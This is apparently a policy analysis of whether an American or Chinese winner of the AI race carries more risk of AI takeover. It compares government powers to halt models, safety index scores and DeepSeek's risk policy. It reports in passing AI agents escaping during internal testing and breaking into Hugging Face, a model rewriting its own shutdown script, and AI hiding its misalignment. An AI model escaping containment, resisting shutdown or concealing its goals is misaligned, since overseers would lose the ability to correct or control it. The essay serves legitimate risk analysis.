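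When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they made little visible progress. China said in its official account that AI should stay "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The American treasury secretary said the leaders also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, which Thorbecke calls the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. None of these statements commits either country to stopping a dangerous project or to letting the other check that it has stopped.

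Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to keep the world safe. Z.ai is trying to build such systems, so he has reason to want an agreement that would also bind its competitors.

### Models that nobody can recall

The Commerce Department's order could cut off Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled the computers that ran the model. If Anthropic had released the weights, the same order would have stopped Anthropic's service but left every downloaded copy working. A government that discovers a danger in an open-weight model after release can punish the developer, remove the files from websites it controls and ban the model's use, but it can't delete copies in other countries.

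Open-weight release affects China more because its companies release more of their best models this way. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. AI Safety in China summarises work by two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, who found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre and three levels of risk, based on how capable a model is and how widely it could spread.

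The largest models need many expensive chips, so governments could partly contain a dangerous one by ordering cloud companies to stop running it in their data centres. China's AI Industry Alliance chose cloud providers as the main point of control for OpenClaw. But if 10,000 servers worldwide were running a model and governments shut down 99 percent of them, 100 would remain. A shutdown on that scale might be enough to reduce ordinary crime, but it would be much less reassuring if each remaining copy were trying to spread.

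Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall quotes, doubts that restricting American developers would keep powerful models away from malicious people elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on one country's rules. It is also a reason to put more weight on inspection before release, since no single government can stop every copy of a model afterward. China already has an inspection system that could do this, if it tested for the right dangers and covered models whose developers publish the parameters without running a chatbot.

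Keeping models closed helps a government only as long as the developer can contain them, because a closed model that copied itself out of the developer's computers would be just as hard to recall as an openly released one.

### What each state could stop, and what it has shown it would stop

China's government could stop almost any project it knew about, at any stage, and no court or rival official would block it. It has shown it will stop companies that threaten financial stability, social policy or censorship. It has not publicly stopped a frontier developer from training or releasing a model out of concern that the model might escape control.

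The American government could stop the release of a closed model, and it has done so once by order and once by request. Its authority over training is less certain, since export controls leave American employees free to continue and nobody has tested whether other federal powers could stop them. The states can demand information about internal risks and sue a company afterwards. OpenAI's own decisions to halt training in the summer of 2026 are the closest America has come to stopping a misaligned system during development.

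Both governments have thus shown more willingness to control what reaches the public than what happens inside laboratories. How much this reduces takeover risk depends on where the danger first appears. Let f be the share of dangerous projects that would escape control before release, s_i the chance that the government stops one of those in time, and s_p the chance that it stops one that would escape only after release. Its overall chance of success is

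s = f·s_i + (1 − f)·s_p

Suppose a government would stop 80 percent of the projects that become dangerous after release but only 10 percent of those that become dangerous before it. If the two kinds are equally common, the government stops 45 percent overall. If nine in ten become dangerous before release, it stops only 17 percent. That is barely more than the 15 percent China had to stop in the earlier example to make up for less careful developers, and that example assumed the American government stopped none.

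The Hugging Face attack suggests that f may be high, because a developer's most capable agents work inside the company long before customers can use them. China could more easily stop a dangerous project once its leaders knew about it and wanted to act, but American officials have better ways to find out about one. Chinese officials could close much of that gap by requiring developers to report their internal models and testing those models for loss of control. American officials would need a law that lets them halt training, and they would have to be willing to use it against a company that is ahead of China.

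## How well today's practices predict those of a winner

The takeover risks r_H and r_R depend on what one developer does when it builds a system that nobody else can match. Most of the evidence describes about a dozen developers in 2026. That evidence is useful for forecasting only if one of those developers wins and still behaves roughly as it does now.

### Which developer would win

The Future of Life Institute's index scores, which are out of 4.3, give a rough idea of how much the winner's identity matters.

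| Group | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | 1.78 | 0.65 (xAI) | 2.66 (Anthropic) |
| Three leading American companies | 2.32 | 2.01 (Google DeepMind) | 2.66 (Anthropic) |
| Three Chinese companies | 0.74 | 0.47 (DeepSeek) | 0.88 (Z.ai) |

The American companies' average score is 1.04 points above the Chinese companies' average, but the best and worst American companies are 2.01 points apart. xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. You could therefore predict the winner's score better if you knew which American company it would be than if you knew only that it would be American.

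A plain average also gives xAI the same weight as Anthropic, but r_H should weight each company by its chance of winning. If only the three leaders can win, with equal chances, the expected American score is 2.32 and the gap with China grows to 1.58. If xAI has a one-in-three chance and the leaders share the rest equally, the expected score falls to 1.76.

The Chinese average is a weaker guide because it predates the autumn's changes and leaves out Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance, any of which might be the Chinese winner.

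Scores can change quickly. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and DeepSeek's grade dropped from a D to an F. These changes took seven months, and a forecast about the winner may have to cover several years.

Even a perfectly stable score would not give the probability that a developer loses control of its AI. The grading scale comes from American universities, and nobody has measured how often developers with an A lose control. If each extra point cut takeover risk by 10 percentage points, the gap between the two countries' averages would mean a difference in risk of about 10 percentage points. But if safety work helped only once a company scored above 3, the gap would make no difference to risk, because no company in either country has reached that level.

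The index can't show which supposition is closer to the truth, but the second is hard to dismiss because the expert panel thought even the leading companies' plans for superintelligence were inadequate.

### The same argument between companies at home

Developers also make the careless-rival argument about companies in their own country. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that a less careful developer would take the lead, and that reasoning applies equally whether the developer is in China or the United States.

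Someone who fears a Chinese victory because of takeover risk has the same reason to fear a careless American winner. When one American company loses to another, the difference in values may be small, so the loss would come mostly from the difference in safety. Judged by the index alone, Anthropic is further from xAI than from Z.ai. A person who often mentions the carelessness of Chinese laboratories but never that of xAI probably has some other reason for wanting America to win.

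If the index ranks companies correctly, only Anthropic's competitors are all less careful than it is. By that ranking, OpenAI should be content to lose to Anthropic, and Meta to any of the top three. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first and to help it instead, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing hard.

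*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a more drastic choice for a responsible company that is ahead: it could stop making its models more capable, let others overtake it, and give them its safety methods. The others might not use those methods successfully. The roadmap treats this objection as plausible but warns that it may be self-serving.

That warning also applies between countries. An American developer has a motive to believe that Chinese companies would ignore its safety methods. Some might, but Z.ai has already endorsed the principle that developers should be wary of penalising a model for what it writes in its private reasoning.

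### Whether safety follows capability

A Chinese company that took the lead might not behave as Chinese companies do today. An optimistic hypothesis is that developers start to take safety seriously when their own models become dangerous, so a Chinese leader would resemble Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026. A pessimistic hypothesis is that a developer skips safety work while catching up, and so lacks the staff and habits for it once it leads.

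The earlier example gave the American winner a 60 percent chance of doing the extra safety work and the Chinese winner 30 percent. Let c be the share of this gap that closes by the time a Chinese developer leads. The extra takeover risk from a Chinese victory is then

r_R − r_H = 0.12(1 − c)

If the gap closes completely, the extra risk disappears. If it closes halfway, 6 percentage points of extra risk remain. If catching up instead cuts the Chinese developer's chance of doing the work to 15 percent, the gap widens by half (c is −0.5) and the extra risk rises to 18 percentage points.

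The best evidence for the optimistic hypothesis is very recent. DeepSeek had published no safety framework until 3 December 2026, when it released a 12-page summary of its risk policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication and self-improvement.

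- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can publish its weights under standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it is to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails and consider releasing it in phases. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release.
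- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it documents a safety margin below its red lines.

DeepSeek will therefore have to do more safety work as it approaches the frontier. If it took the lead, its best models would probably be L3 in most areas. The policy also refers to red lines from the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so at least one commercial developer now uses that framework.

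DeepSeek's risk management policy has some serious gaps. Its strictest condition applies to publishing weights, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assesses its website and API separately. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says that the policy's tiers apply to models the company has not yet released, which is encouraging. But none of the conditions in these reports would make DeepSeek stop training a model or using it internally. Internal use can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped during internal testing.

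The tiers are also relative to other developers' models. If American companies release stronger closed models, a DeepSeek model could move from L3 to L2 without becoming safer. If every leading model were dangerous, a model slightly weaker than the best open-weight model would still be L1. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews adds that the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models.

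DeepSeek published the policy about a week after Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, in which the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without added guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The policy probably wasn't a response to the assessment, because a company is unlikely to write such rules and set up a committee in a week. DeepSeek probably prepared for the assessment and the policy's release at the same time.

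Capability alone doesn't explain when DeepSeek published its safety policy. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. DeepSeek had models of that standard by the end of 2024, but its policy came 39 months after Anthropic's. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and if safety work followed capability directly, DeepSeek's policy should have trailed Anthropic's by a similar amount.

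Perhaps developers adopt safety policies when they near the frontier, because they can no longer say that someone else has already released something more dangerous. DeepSeek's tiers follow this reasoning. But DeepSeek was also near the frontier in January 2025, when its R1 model alarmed American investors, and it published no such policy then.

The other Chinese precautions of autumn 2026 are similarly ambiguous. They followed a jump in the hacking ability of Chinese models, as the optimistic hypothesis would predict, but they also followed new government guidance and months of alarm about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. If the alarm was the main cause, the precautions could weaken as it subsides.

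Five Chinese companies added to their safety work while Chinese developers were short of computing power and seemed to be falling further behind. This counts against the pessimistic hypothesis, which predicts that a developer desperate to catch up would cut its safety work. However, most of the new measures dealt with misuse and caused little delay, so they don't show what these companies would do if safety required a long halt.

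American companies that are behind the leaders don't follow a consistent pattern either. In the first half of 2026, Meta's safety practices improved and xAI's got worse. The leaders weakened their promises to pause, so even a Chinese company that fully matched their safety practices might be copying a standard that was falling.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker, launched in December, that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst, which is worrying because most Chinese developers release open-weight models today. The finding is weaker evidence about a Chinese winner, which would have good commercial and military reasons to keep its best model closed.

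No developer in either country has yet had to decide whether to halt on the way to superintelligence, as a winner might. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said in a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that he expects a careful developer would need to halt several times, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so the developer couldn't rely on finding and fixing each fault. He thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year.

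Anthropic's delay in late 2026 lasted at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. These are the best examples of restraint so far, but both are much shorter than the delay Kokotajlo has in mind. A company that accepts six weeks might accept a delay of a year if its evidence of danger were strong enough, or six weeks might be its limit.

### If a government takes charge

The winner may be a government project, or a company that a government closely controls. The American government is already moving some way in this direction. It restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

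Hashim and colleagues also describe three bills before Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. If rules like these take effect, the least careful American companies will have to change the most, and xAI's current score will be less useful for predicting how it would behave if it won.

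A full government takeover would change more. Suppose a Chinese company is one month ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and four months ahead of the Americans. It can spend one month on safety before another company overtakes it. If the state merged the Chinese companies or halted the others, the leading company would have four months. An American government could do the same for a leading American company. Either government might prefer to spend the extra months on weapons.

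State control would probably also bring secrecy, which would end many of the practices that outsiders can observe, such as system cards, independent tests and public incident reports. The researchers and their monitoring tools could remain, and that would preserve some of the American advantage, because American companies have far more alignment staff. But officials would then decide whether to act on a researcher's warning, and a company's record is little help in predicting what they would do.

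### Published estimates

Several published estimates cover takeover risk under different conditions, but hardly any compare an American winner with a Chinese one. The closest is the forum participant's guess that "maybe" two-fifths of the badness of a Chinese victory comes from added takeover risk. The participant warned that part of this added risk may reflect how close the race is.

The guess does not settle how much takeover risk a Chinese victory adds, because that depends partly on how much a future under Chinese control is worth relative to one under American control. If an American victory carries a 50 percent risk of takeover, then under the first version of the loss formula a two-fifths share implies a Chinese risk of about 67 percent when that relative value is 0.2, 61 percent when it is 0.6, and 53 percent when it is 0.9. The added risk across these cases ranges from 3 to 17 percentage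 points.

The 50 percent figure is Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate for a developer that spends an extra 5 percent on safety. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates a 7 percent risk of takeover if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In the plans between these extremes, the American government secures one to three years, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, or a small team inside a company works with little support.

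These plans differ in how much time and political will are available. The gap between the best and worst is 68 points, compared with 12 points between the American and Chinese winners in the earlier example. An American winner that made almost no effort could be much more dangerous than a Chinese winner with several years and a government that wanted to use them well.

Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. Even if the United States and China agreed to a verified slowdown lasting until about 2040, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for strong cooperation, though the two may not be counting quite the same outcomes.

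*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the winner is a responsible American company with a lead of one to twelve months and leaders willing to slow down for several months. All these figures are personal judgements by people who have thought hard about the problem, and there are no past cases to check them against.

### How safe a rival would have to be

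A reader who prefers their own side's values can still ask how much safer the rival would have to be for its victory to be the better outcome. A rival victory is better when (1 − r_R)V_R is greater than (1 − r_H)V_H. Setting V_H to 1 and rearranging gives

r_R < 1 − (1 − r_H)/V_R

With V_R = 0.6 and r_H = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or one-sixth. For the two victories to be equally good, the rival would have to cut the risk of takeover to a third of the home side's. The table shows the rival risk at which this happens for other values of r_H and V_R.

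| Takeover risk if the home side wins | V_R = 0.3 | V_R = 0.6 | V_R = 0.8 | V_R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | None | None | None | 7% |
| 25% | None | None | 6% | 25% |
| 50% | None | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| 75% | 17% | 58% | 69% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% | 83% | 88% | 90% |

"None" means that a rival victory would be worse than a home victory even if the rival were perfectly safe. This is true whenever the home side's takeover risk is smaller than the share of value lost under the rival's control. With V_R = 0.6, that share is 0.4, so a reader who puts the home side's risk below 40 percent should prefer a home victory no matter how careful the rival is.

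When the risk is high, small differences in safety matter more than differences in values. If the home side has a 90 percent chance of losing control of its AI and V_R is 0.6, a rival with an 83 percent chance of losing control is just as good a winner. People who are very pessimistic about alignment therefore have the strongest reason to ask which country is more careful, unless they think AI takeover is certain whoever wins.

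The one-sixth figure would be hard for a Chinese winner to reach. In the earlier example, a developer that was certain to do the extra safety work still had a 50 percent chance of losing control. Reaching one-sixth would therefore require the Chinese government to stop two out of every three dangerous systems in time. If the developer had only a 30 percent chance of doing the work, the government would have to stop nearly four in five. The illustrative estimate was that it would stop about 14 percent.

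Uncertainty about China doesn't make the one-sixth target easier to reach, because the formula uses only the average risk. Suppose the risk would be 10 percent if the party proved determined and competent, and 70 percent if it didn't. The reader would have to be about 89 percent sure of the favourable case for the average to fall to one-sixth.

A reader who thinks the two futures are almost equally good needs a much smaller difference in risk to prefer a Chinese victory. With V_R = 0.95 and r_H = 0.5, a Chinese victory is better if its takeover risk is below 47 percent, three points below r_H. Index scores, model tests and published estimates could not reliably detect a difference that small.

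A Chinese reader can do the same calculation. One who puts the risk of AI takeover under a Chinese winner at 60 percent, and values an American-controlled future at 0.6 times a Chinese-controlled one, should prefer an American victory if the takeover risk under an American winner is below one in three.
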